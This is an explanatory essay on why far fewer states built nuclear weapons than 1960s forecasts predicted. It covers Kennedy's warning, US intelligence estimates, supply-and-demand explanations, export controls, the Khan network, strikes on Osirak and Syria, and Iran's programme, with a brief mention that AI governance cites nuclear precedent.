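# Why Fewer States Built Nuclear Weapons Than Predicted: Supply, Demand and the Comparison with AI

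## What was forecast in 1963 and what happened

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. In *The President's News Conference* (1963), President John F. Kennedy warned that the 1970s might bring a world with as many as 25 nuclear-armed nations. In 2026, only nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

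Historians and political scientists disagree about why fewer states built nuclear weapons than predicted. Some argue that a bomb is hard to make and that the states with the ingredients tightly controlled them. Others reply that many governments could have built one but did not want it enough. The answer matters outside nuclear policy too, because people who hope to limit the spread of the most dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) often cite nuclear weapons as a precedent.

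Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of U-235, a type of uranium atom that makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. Plutonium forms inside a nuclear reactor, and a chemical plant then separates it from the used fuel. Civilian nuclear industries use much of the same equipment, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, which are accounting and inspections meant to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which did not exist when Kennedy spoke, came into force in 1970. Under it, most states renounce nuclear weapons in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks.

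### Kennedy's warning

Kennedy made his remark on 21 March 1963, after a reporter asked whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. He said he did, because he feared that "unless we are successful, there may be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4" at the start of the 1970s, and perhaps 15 or 20 by 1975. He then said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons.

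Kennedy's figures were totals that included the existing nuclear states, though later writers have not always agreed on this. In the transcript, the "4" in "10 instead of 4" were the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and France, and the larger figures continue the same series. His 15 to 25 nuclear states would thus have included something like 11 to 21 new ones. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) describes a warning that fifteen to twenty-five states "might obtain" a military nuclear capability, which a reader could easily take as a count of new nuclear states.

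People who quote the number tend to leave out Kennedy's condition, "unless we are successful". Success meant a test ban, and he was defending the negotiations against critics in Congress and the armed forces, so he had good reason to stress what might happen without one. That does not make him insincere, but his figures were a warning about one possible future, and it would be unfair to judge them as a best guess.

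Kennedy had already given similar numbers in a televised debate with Richard Nixon on 13 October 1960. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes him as saying that "10, 15, or 20 nations will have a nuclear capacity" by the end of the next presidential term in 1964. He attached no condition that time. By the end of 1964, five states had tested a bomb, including China, which first did so in October. Kennedy could have argued that "capacity" means being able to build a weapon rather than having one. By that standard his number was not absurd, as the government's secret studies show.

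### McNamara's list

Lavoy traces the 1963 warning to a secret memorandum that Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, sent to Kennedy that February. The memorandum can only be part of the explanation, because Kennedy had been using similar numbers for more than two years, but it gave him names and dates. McNamara thought that eight new states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. He wrote that many more could follow soon after, because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five. Added to the existing four, the eight new states would make twelve, which is between Kennedy's forecasts of ten for 1970 and fifteen or twenty for 1975.

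Lavoy's text and the table he reproduces from McNamara's memorandum differ on which eight countries the forecast covered. The text names China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. The table has no date for Australia and no entry for South Africa, but it gives Canada and Italy dates well inside the decade. Four months after the memorandum, American intelligence agencies drew up their own list in the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963). It has the same eight countries that have dates in McNamara's table, so this section scores the forecast on those eight.

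| Country | Years to a first test after a decision to build, as estimated in 1963 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| China | Already building; test possible in 1964 | Tested in October 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Never built a weapon |
| Israel | 2–3 | Had weapons by the late 1960s, on most accounts; has never confirmed it |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Did secret weapons research; never built a weapon |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Never built a weapon |
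| India | 4–5 | Exploded a device in May 1974; declared itself a nuclear-weapon state in 1998 |
| Italy | 5–6 | Never built a weapon |
| Japan | 5–6 | Never built a weapon |

Two of the eight countries had the bomb by the end of 1973. India followed a few months later, and the other five have not acquired it since. Lavoy's version of the list is more accurate over the long run because it includes South Africa, which later built weapons, but its result for 1973 is the same.

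McNamara's table covers nineteen countries, even Norway and Czechoslovakia, but omits Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which all later built nuclear weapons. A list based on industrial strength will rank Italy and Canada near the top and leave out a poorer state whose government is willing to spend decades on the project.

According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), McNamara thought it improbable that every country able to build the bomb would do so within the decade, given the heavy cost and the likely international pressure. He also rated each country's motive, and put several of his eight at "low" or "very low", so the eight were only candidates. At the press conference, Kennedy gave numbers on the same scale, but his only qualification was the word "may".

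### What intelligence analysts expected

By 1963, American officials had spent six years listing countries that might build nuclear weapons. In May 1957 the State Department's intelligence bureau finished what the Wilson Center calls the first comprehensive US government report on the spread of nuclear weapons. The bureau's analysts expected France, Sweden and West Germany to have nuclear weapons within ten years, but only France did.

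The first National Intelligence Estimate on the subject came a month later. These estimates are the joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies, and the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) collects the early ones. In 1957 the analysts counted up to ten countries with the potential to make a few weapons. They were nearly certain that "an increasing number of countries" would have them within the decade. They gave Japan an even chance and thought a Swedish bomb likely. They did not know that the French government had already made the basic decisions on its programme.

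In 1958 the analysts dropped the blanket prediction and began assessing each country separately. By September 1960, seven months after the first French test, they considered Sweden, West Germany and Japan unlikely to start weapons programmes unless the world situation or their domestic politics changed. In 1961 they distinguished countries that had decided to build weapons from those that only had the ability, though they put Sweden, West Germany and Japan in the "likely" group.

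The June 1963 estimate is the most useful of the series because the analysts answered two questions separately, starting with which countries could build nuclear weapons. They thought the technical barriers were coming down. Natural uranium had become much easier to buy, and more than a hundred reactors, mostly small research ones, were running or under construction in countries without nuclear weapons. A state with a decent industrial base could reach a first explosion for $140 million to $180 million, and could then make one or two small bombs a year for another $20 million to $30 million. The National Security Archive puts the upper figure at a little under $1 billion in 2005 dollars. If the cost had fallen by McNamara's factor of two to five, a first explosion would have cost between $28 million and $90 million. By the analysts' reckoning, eight countries besides the existing four had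 the means to field nuclear weapons within ten years.

The CIA analysts thought far fewer countries would build nuclear weapons than could. They believed that only China had started a weapons programme, and that Israel would probably try to build weapons within the next several years unless outside pressure stopped it. The other six had kept to peaceful work. The analysts expected Japan to be more reluctant than most. They expected the West Germans to stay out over the next few years, though West German interest would rise if they came to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. Three months after Kennedy's press conference, the analysts concluded that there would be no widespread proliferation in the coming decade.

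Ability gave them eight names and intention gave them two, China and Israel. Those are the two that had the bomb by 1973.

The analysts got some of the right answers with the wrong facts. They thought Sweden's nuclear programme was peaceful, when the Swedish military was running covert weapons research. They thought the same of India, which according to Lavoy had by then been working secretly on a bomb for years. They were right that China would most likely test a device in late 1964 or later, but they expected it to use plutonium from a small reactor, and China used enriched uranium. Sweden shows why researchers now distinguish between exploring a weapon, pursuing one through a dedicated programme, and acquiring it. A state can start this process and then stop, and a forecaster who looks only at acquisition will miss that.

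Still, the analysts wrote that political and military considerations would probably matter more than "differences in national wealth and technical skill". Rostow (1964) went further in *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, a memorandum he wrote a month after the Chinese test. He described the decision to build as a political and military calculation made at the top of each government. He argued that anyone who wanted to slow proliferation should find out what went into that calculation in each capital and try to influence it directly. He was impatient with the existing approach, which he thought swung between grand arms control schemes and occasional light pressure.

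### Ability mistaken for intent

Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed six decades of forecasts by governments and independent experts and found them consistently too pessimistic, the independent experts more so than the intelligence agencies. He attributes the early Cold War errors partly to an "incorrect emphasis on technology as the driving factor". Forecasters assumed that countries able to build the bomb would build it, so their early lists were full of rich industrial countries. Yusuf rates the spread expected between 1949 and 1964 as high among developed countries and low among developing ones, and he reverses these ratings for the period after the Chinese test.

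Yusuf's diagnosis fits the 1957 estimate and Kennedy's debate remark better than the 1963 estimate, which explicitly put politics ahead of technology. Yusuf also writes that intelligence estimates "completely missed" China's nuclear progress, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast that put the first Chinese test in roughly the right season. The documents give a more mixed picture than his summary. A more sceptical view was available inside the government by 1960, but the public heard the larger number in 1963.

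Better reasoning about motives did not produce reliable forecasts either. In 1964 the analysts thought the odds were against a Japanese bomb, partly because of opposition at home, and thought West Germany unlikely to build one. Both judgements were sound. But they did not predict Israel's bomb (National Security Archive, *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*), though they had been right about Israel a year earlier. In 1966 they expected only India to start a programme in the next several years. They thought Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa were the countries most likely to want the bomb within a decade, and judged that all three would need "substantial outside help" to get it, but South Africa did not.

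India's test in 1974 brought the pessimism back. A mid-1970s government report listed Iran, Libya, Taiwan and South Africa among the "threshold states" that could acquire nuclear capabilities, but only South Africa did. As late as 1982, American analysts treated further proliferation as more a question of when than of whether. But in a 1985 assessment quoted by Lavoy, they found that the incentives of decision makers in the developing world "have not been as strong as once thought". They added that the costs of a programme had risen over the previous decade and that the expected gains had fallen.

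Yusuf credits the forecasters with having identified, between them, every state that eventually built the bomb. But they could not tell those states apart from the larger number of possible nuclear states on their lists that never built it.

### The record since 1963

Six more states have built nuclear weapons since Kennedy's press conference: China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Only South Africa has given them up. According to Lavoy, it began a crash programme in 1973 and produced six bombs that aircraft could deliver. Its government ended the programme in 1989 and dismantled the weapons and the equipment used to make them. Four states already had nuclear weapons when Kennedy spoke, so nine have them today.

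Three more states, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, had nuclear weapons they had not built, because parts of the Soviet arsenal were on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Moscow kept control of the launch codes, and by the end of 1996 all three had sent the warheads to Russia. Whether they counted as nuclear powers depends on whether the term means having the weapons within one's borders or being able to fire them.

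Any count for the 1970s is similarly ambiguous, because Israel has never acknowledged its arsenal and India described its 1974 explosion as peaceful. Kennedy had feared that there would be 15 or 20 nuclear powers in 1975, but there were six, or seven including India.

The prediction may have proved wrong because people heeded the warning. Lavoy describes how alarm over proliferation led the Kennedy administration to pursue a ban on atmospheric tests, propose a shared Atlantic nuclear force that might satisfy West Germany, and look for ways to soften the effect of a Chinese bomb on China's neighbours. He adds that non-proliferation became a top priority under President Lyndon Johnson and that proliferation slowed as a result.

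That may be right, but he offers little evidence of causation beyond the order of events. The shared Atlantic force was never created. Burr and Montford report that analysts at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency did not expect the test ban to be much of an obstacle by itself, though they thought it would improve the chances of other measures. The intelligence agencies were already forecasting slow proliferation in June 1963, before the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed the limited test ban and years before the NPT, so at least some of the restraint preceded both treaties. But the United States was already protecting West Germany and Japan by then, so the early date does not show that the restraint was independent of American policy.

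### Supply, demand and price

Economists' terms are a convenient way to sort the explanations. If hardly anyone in a town owns a motorcycle, the cause may be on the supply side, where the shops have none or refuse to sell to local people who still want one. It may be on the demand side, where the buses are good and most residents wouldn't ride a motorcycle even if they were given one. Or it may be a price effect, where a resident still wants a motorcycle and could buy one locally, but the insurance costs more than she will pay. A lower premium would lead her to buy one, but it wouldn't change the mind of a neighbour who likes the bus.

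The supply side consists of the factors that determine whether a state that wants the bomb can get it: materials, equipment, skill, outside help, and the efforts of other states to deny them. The demand side consists of the factors that determine how much a state wants the bomb, such as threats from enemies, protection by allies, prestige, shared standards of acceptable conduct, and domestic interests. A price effect is a barrier or penalty that deters a state from acting on its wish for the bomb without changing that wish. Price effects are easy to misread because, from outside, a government that shelves its programme to avoid losing foreign aid looks much like one that has lost interest. The two will behave differently if the aid stops mattering.

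All the countries on the 1963 list were capable states, meaning they had the industry, money and skills to build a nuclear weapon within about a decade if they chose to. Inability therefore cannot explain why Canada, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany have no bomb. Cost and international pressure, which were McNamara's own reasons for doubting that all the candidates would go ahead, might explain some of it, because both could deter even a state that wanted a bomb.

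The cost figures can mislead because the cheap programme was very small. A state could afford a bomb and still find a useful arsenal too expensive. The CIA analysts estimated that a programme making 15 to 30 weapons a year would cost 600 to 700 million dollars initially and 70 to 100 million a year after that, excluding advanced missiles and aircraft to carry the weapons. France had already spent 2.5 billion dollars on its nuclear programme, at least two-thirds of it on military-related work. One or two crude bombs a year might have been of some use to Israel against its neighbours, but they would have done little for West Germany against the Soviet Union.

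Supply matters more for countries further down McNamara's table. The analysts judged that a state without a substantial technological base could not produce nuclear weapons without considerable foreign help, whatever it spent. Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, lacked such a base. McNamara rated its motive as moderate to high and put its first test more than ten years away. Its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, asked both the Soviet Union and China for nuclear weapons. Both refused, Lavoy writes, and Egypt abandoned its attempt to acquire them after its defeat in the war of June 1967.

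## Material barriers, export controls and attacks on facilities

The finished weapons that Nasser asked for would have spared Egypt the hardest part of a nuclear programme, which is making fissile material.

### Making fissile material

The enrichment route starts with natural uranium, in which about 7 atoms in every 1,000 are U-235 and nearly all the rest are U-238. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to exploit the small difference in their weight. The usual machine is the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder full of uranium gas in which the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant passes it through hundreds or thousands of them. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, puts the centrifuges' speed at about 300 metres per second, roughly the speed of sound, and notes that inexperienced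 engineers often struggle to stop them spinning out of control.

Power reactors run on uranium with 2 to 3 per cent U-235, while a weapon needs about 90 per cent. Fuhrmann points out in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* that a country able to make reactor fuel would not find weapon-grade uranium much harder to make. This is because more than three-quarters of the U-238 that has to be removed for a weapon is already gone at 3 per cent. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, a plant has to remove about 770 atoms of U-238 to reach 3 per cent and only about 225 more to reach 90 per cent, ignoring the U-235 that a real plant loses along the way.

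The plutonium route needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium chemically. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water to slow their neutrons suit this purpose best, and they can run on natural uranium, so the owner needs no enrichment plant. Most power reactors use ordinary water instead. Their plutonium would also work in a weapon, but they need enriched fuel, which most of their owners import. A reactor is harder to hide than a hall of centrifuges.

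A bomb requires only a small amount of fissile material. The IAEA assumes that a state could make one from roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium. Even with no losses, extracting that much U-235 would take about three and a half tonnes of natural uranium.

Most of the money in a weapons programme also goes on fissile material. In the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium accounted for more than four-fifths of the spending, and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos for about 4 per cent. Design still takes skill, particularly for an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the fissile core from all sides. According to Kroenig, designs for such weapons are not public, and Pakistan would probably have had great difficulty without Chinese drawings.

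Money does not guarantee fissile material. The Iraqi government spent many billions of dollars and never had a bomb. Between 1981 and 1991, its scientists tried gas centrifuges, chemical enrichment, ion exchange and lasers, and failed with each before they settled on electromagnetic separation, which sorts atoms with large magnets.

### Help from other states

A government can avoid much of this trial and error if a more experienced state helps. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. France then built a large plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, handed over a weapon design and trained Israeli scientists. By 1967 Israel could assemble a bomb. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant worked, so the Pakistanis also gained practical knowledge that they could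 not have got from blueprints.

To test how much such help matters, Kroenig counts a state as having received "sensitive nuclear assistance" if a capable supplier helped it design or build a weapon, gave it a significant quantity of weapon-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could produce such material. Help with research reactors, power reactors or missiles does not count. He requires at least two sources for each case and finds twelve recipients: China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea.

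His data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He used a Cox model to estimate how much a given factor multiplies the chance that a country without the bomb will acquire it in any one year. After he allowed for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, democracy and trade, sensitive assistance raised that chance by 711 per cent, or about eightfold. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the increase was 338 per cent, a little over fourfold. When he compared recipients only with the non-recipients most like them, the estimated increase was more than 1,200 per cent.

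These percentages are based on very few cases. Nine countries acquired the bomb in that period, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. Given Kroenig's standard errors, the eightfold effect could plausibly be anywhere from about twofold to twenty-eightfold. For the countries with weapons programmes, the plausible range is from almost no effect to about seventeenfold.

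His measure is also crude. It records only yes or no, so French help with a Japanese reprocessing plant counts the same as a Chinese bomb design for Pakistan. He lists Egypt as a recipient because France helped it with reprocessing from 1980, yet he also uses Egypt as his example of a state that made no progress because it could not find a supplier.

A further difficulty is that suppliers choose whom to help, and the states that ask for a reprocessing plant are often the ones that already want a bomb. Kroenig's matched comparison pairs countries with similar wealth, rivalries and alliances, but it does not match them on how much they wanted nuclear weapons. His test restricted to countries with weapons programmes comes closer to accounting for this, and it gives his smallest and least certain estimate. Outside help very probably lets a government that is already pursuing nuclear weapons get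 them sooner, but this does not explain why so few governments pursued them.

Kroenig himself goes further and concludes that proliferation depends on which states can get nuclear weapons rather than which states want them. His strongest evidence is industrial capacity, which he defines as producing steel domestically and having more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity generation. States that met this definition were about thirty times as likely to acquire the bomb as those that did not. But the five countries on the 1963 list that never built the bomb were all industrial too, so industrial capacity may be nearly necessary for building the bomb while giving states little reason to build it.

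Most nuclear trade is less sensitive than anything on Kroenig's list. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to complete them, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that most people would think harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

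Fuhrmann argues that civilian nuclear cooperation can increase a country's demand for weapons as well as its ability to build them. Cooperation provides technology and trained people. It also creates a nuclear bureaucracy, which he thinks makes the government more willing to try to build a bomb. A country that had no interest in weapons when it signed a cooperation agreement might become interested later, when a threat appears and it already has the experts.

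Help from international bodies raises the same worry. Part of the IAEA's job is to assist its members with peaceful nuclear technology. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) linked the agency's technical aid on the fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, to a higher risk of proliferation.

In his dissertation, Fuhrmann found that states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive civilian nuclear technology, and that states legally committed not to build them were less likely to receive it. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) argues that suppliers use nuclear trade for strategic ends, helping allies and the enemies of their enemies. These countries may have their own reasons to want a bomb. Some of the apparent effect of civilian aid could therefore come from which countries receive it.

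### Many reactors, few weapons programmes

Civilian nuclear technology does not lead naturally to weapons, and many states have had one without pursuing the other. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) lists 28 states that had a power reactor running or under construction at some point up to 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons. They include Belgium, Canada, Mexico and the Philippines, as well as countries in dangerous regions, such as Finland, Japan and both Germanys. Four of the 28, Sweden, Switzerland, Romania and Yugoslavia, seriously considered a weapon but went no further.

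Seventeen states have pursued nuclear weapons since 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying electricity to a grid. Seven of them had no nuclear energy programme while they pursued weapons. Only five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) started an energy programme first, and Miller doubts that Iran should count because work on its reactor had stopped by the time its weapons effort began. Only Argentina had a working power reactor before it began its weapons effort, and historians dispute whether it ever meant to build a bomb.

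Civilian demand extended beyond the countries that built nuclear power stations. More than twenty others signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began a power reactor. Bangladesh, Ghana, Jamaica, Norway and Peru are among the countries that had research reactors but no nuclear power programme. Governments wanted electricity, medical isotopes, trained physicists and a share in a modern industry, and most of them did not want a weapon.

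Miller also finds that between 1954 and 2000, countries with a power reactor running or under construction started a weapons programme in 0.51 per cent of years, compared with 0.20 per cent for other countries. These rates rest on only four cases in the first group and eleven in the second. Once he allows for wealth and industry, an energy programme raises the odds of starting a weapons programme by about 40 per cent, an effect that chance could easily produce. In the same model, industrial capacity multiplies the odds by more than seven.

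He concedes that any effect is hard to detect when events are this rare, so his failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. The plain count of 28 states is better evidence against the old fear that reactors lead to bombs.

Miller and Fuhrmann measure different things, so their findings can appear to contradict each other. Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria all signed agreements related to nuclear power and never began building a power reactor, yet pursued the bomb. Fuhrmann counts them as recipients of civilian help, while Miller counts them as countries without an energy programme. The findings could both be right if training and small reactors give a government useful skills, while a full power programme also gives it something to lose.

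Miller attributes the weak link to two political drawbacks of a power programme. The first is that it attracts attention, because power stations are easy to watch, involve regular purchases from foreign firms and usually come with safeguards. To test this, he used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing the bomb. The analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 14.8 per cent of assessments where the country also had an energy programme, and in 51.5 per cent where it did not.

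The figures for overestimates complicate Miller's account. Analysts overestimated the weapons programme in 48.1 per cent of assessments of countries with energy programmes, against 15.2 per cent for other countries. After subtracting both overestimates and underestimates, only about a third of assessments in each group were accurate. Reactors made American officials more suspicious but not noticeably better informed. That suspicion may still be enough to deter a government that fears pressure. The declassified assessments are also an incomplete sample, as Miller acknowledges, because governments do not release their mistaken assessments at random.

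An energy programme also exposes a country seeking weapons to sanctions. The United States imposed sanctions in 29 per cent of the years in which a country pursued weapons alongside an energy programme, against 8.9 per cent of the years in which a country did so without one. Such sanctions can badly hurt a power industry. When Miller wrote, thirty-one countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made the fuel rods for ordinary water-cooled reactors, so a country that broke its promises could lose its fuel. This threat makes pursuing weapons less attractive but not impossible, and it only works on governments that want the electricity.

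Sweden shows how a civilian programme meant to help a state build a bomb could also hinder it. In the late 1940s, Swedish planners designed their energy programme so that it could yield plutonium as a side effect. But they bought the heavy water for their reactors from the United States, and using it for weapons would have violated the spirit of the supply agreement. They also needed a reprocessing plant, which would not have made economic sense for their small power programme until 1975. By 1963 officials had worked out that reactors running on enriched uranium and ordinary water would be cheaper. The United States would supply the fuel, subject to American inspections, and kept the price low to encourage that choice. Sweden could still have built a separate military reactor, but this would have cost money and damaged American goodwill.

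American threats to cut off nuclear fuel also weighed with Taiwan and South Korea, both of which depended on American protection as well.

France, India, Pakistan and South Africa still acquired weapons while they had energy programmes. France did so before the United States hardened its policy in 1964. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions to continue whatever they did about the bomb, because foreign governments also objected to apartheid. The United States sanctioned India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived the penalties when it wanted their help with other goals. Four of the nine states that pursued weapons alongside an energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight that pursued them without one, but there are too few cases for the difference to be meaningful.

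### Export controls and the Khan network

India's explosion in May 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporters had already begun to discuss common rules, and that September a committee of NPT members published a "trigger list" of equipment and materials whose sale should require IAEA safeguards in the buying country. A wider group of exporters, including France, which had not joined the NPT, began meeting in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agreed to ask buyers for safeguards and a promise of peaceful use, and to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

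The early rules let a buyer accept inspectors at an imported reactor but keep them out of a plant it had built itself. In 1978 the United States made its nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992. In the 1970s American diplomats also tried to stop individual sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Miller judges that in each case they blocked the sale at least in part or obtained tighter safeguards.

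Some later agreements went further and required the buyer to give up the dangerous step of making nuclear fuel. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* discusses American deals of this kind with the United Arab Emirates in 2009 and later with Taiwan. Advocates call this requirement the "gold standard", though the State Department was reluctant to adopt the phrase.

Controls on ordinary industrial goods are harder to write because the goods have many legitimate uses. Fuhrmann gives the example of the lithotripter, a hospital machine that breaks up kidney stones. It needs a very precise electronic switch that can also detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1998, Iraq, which was under a United Nations embargo with an exception for medical equipment, bought several lithotripters and asked for 120 extra switches as spare parts. Germany authorised the export of the machines, but the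 spare switches never arrived.

The network around Abdul Qadeer Khan exploited gaps in the export control lists and differences between national laws. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, the European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers home to Pakistan, which then bought components from European firms, often as separate parts that no list yet covered. By the late 1980s Khan and his associates were selling as well as buying. Kroenig places the transfers to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1987 and 2002. Libya received a weapon design as well as centrifuge equipment.

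By the end, the network was having parts made in Malaysia and shipping them through Dubai, so being refused an export licence in Germany no longer hindered it much. It collapsed after American and British intelligence agencies penetrated it. In October 2003 officials diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and the Libyan government renounced its weapons programme two months later. How much Pakistan's governments knew is still disputed.

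Khan had few customers, even though he offered a nearly complete enrichment programme. Export controls failed to stop him for more than a decade. If many governments had been waiting only for a supplier, the bomb should have spread quickly in those years.

### Why later programmes failed more often

Libya's case is hard to explain if equipment matters most. The country had oil money, a willing leader, a supplier and a bomb design, but it never enriched a useful amount of uranium. Inspectors who arrived after 2003 found much of the equipment still in its boxes.

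In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans counted seven dedicated weapons programmes launched before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten launched after 1970, only three, in South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea, had produced a bomb by the time he wrote, and they took about seventeen years on average. Forecasters in the 1960s had expected later programmes to be faster and more successful, because the technology was becoming older and more widely known.

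Hymans puts much of the blame on management. On his account, a dictator's determination to have the bomb can make his programme worse. Building a bomb takes years of cooperation among scientists and engineers, who must be free to report problems and correct mistakes. In many of the later programmes, rulers treated the state as personal property, promoted loyalists, set impossible deadlines and punished people for reporting bad news. In Iraq under Saddam Hussein, his leading example, scientists moved from one enrichment method to the next under political pressure and made slow progress on most of them.

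The early programmes all appear to have succeeded partly because of what Hymans counts as a dedicated programme. The dataset Miller uses lists Australia and Egypt as pursuing weapons in the mid-1960s, and neither succeeded. The later programmes also faced tighter export controls, more inspections and more American pressure, which could slow even a well-run project. Still, bad management can explain why Libya left boxes unopened, whereas export controls cannot.

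The nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp criticises the controls on different grounds in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). As Miller summarises his argument, a country with fairly modest technical skills could design and run its own gas centrifuges without a reactor or an energy programme, and the plant would emit almost no detectable signals. Most of the countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected.

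If Kemp is right, export controls mainly hold back states that try to buy advanced machines instead of building simple ones. Far more states would then be able to make a bomb than are trying to, and something other than limits on supply would have to explain most of the restraint.

Kemp claims that a competent small team can develop centrifuges. Iraq's failure with them and Kroenig's point about cylinders that crash are obvious objections, but Hymans argues that bad governments struggle to put such a team together and leave it alone. Kemp's and Hymans's arguments fit together reasonably well. They suggest that a state needs organisation and patience, which exporters do not control and which Japan, Sweden and West Germany had plenty of.

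### Osirak and Syria

When controls and pressure fail, a worried government may bomb a nuclear facility. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) find that states are more likely to attack a nuclear programme, and will accept serious consequences for doing so, when they believe its owner might use the weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Safeguards do not rule out an attack. Fuhrmann notes in the introduction to *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that many of the targets were "peaceful" facilities under IAEA inspection.

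In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it had started up. For years many people treated the raid as the model of a successful preventive strike, because it removed Iraq's most obvious source of plutonium and Iraq never built a nuclear weapon.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer disputes that reading in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She argues that Iraq had no real weapons programme before the raid and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. The new programme had to use enrichment, which was slower and harder for Iraq than plutonium, but by 1991 Iraq was probably only a few years from a basic nuclear capability. Iraq lost the programme because it invaded Kuwait and, after the war that followed, inspectors dismantled what they found.

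American intelligence had not detected Iraq's weapon program. In 1983 the CIA reported "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq" and judged that Iraq's chances of building a weapon by the 1990s depended critically on getting a sizeable reactor from abroad. The analysts were watching for another reactor like Osirak, but Iraqi engineers were working on uranium enrichment, which did not require one.

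Nobody can say what Iraq would have done if Israel had not bombed the Osirak reactor. Saddam Hussein might have used it for weapons, although French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have made that difficult to hide. The raid probably removed a route to the bomb that outsiders could monitor, and strengthened his desire for one. A ten-year delay was still valuable to Israel, particularly since the 1991 Gulf War, which had little to do with proliferation, then led to the end of Iraq's program.

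In Syria, unlike Iraq, one attack was enough. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the eastern desert that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a reactor. American officials said that North Korea had helped to build it. Syria had no nuclear power programme that might have drawn attention to the site. After the attack it cleared the ruins and denied having built a reactor, and no evidence has emerged that it tried again. But the conditions in Syria were unusual, because it had fewer scientists than Iraq, relied more heavily on one foreign partner and fell into civil war in 2011.

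### Iran

Several of the supply-side arguments apply to Iran, a much larger case. In the 1960s the United States gave Iran a research reactor and weapon-grade uranium to fuel it. Iran's government began to pursue enrichment in the late 1980s, with help from Khan's network. Once the programme became public, Iranian officials could say that the enriched uranium was for power stations, a legitimate use. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007, with high confidence, that Iran had stopped its weapons work in the autumn of 2003 while continuing to enrich uranium. In the same estimate, they said Iran might be able to produce a weapon as early as 2009, but it had not done so by the summer of 2025.

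By then the material barrier was low. A 2015 agreement had limited Iran to uranium suitable for power reactors, but the United States withdrew in 2018, and from 2021 Iran enriched some of its uranium to 60 per cent. In the atom count above, uranium at 60 per cent has about 12 of the original 1,000 atoms left, and only 4 more must be removed to reach weapon grade.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and nine days later the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the complex at Isfahan. Iran came under attack again in 2026. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the 2025 attacks began. By the agency's measure, that would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

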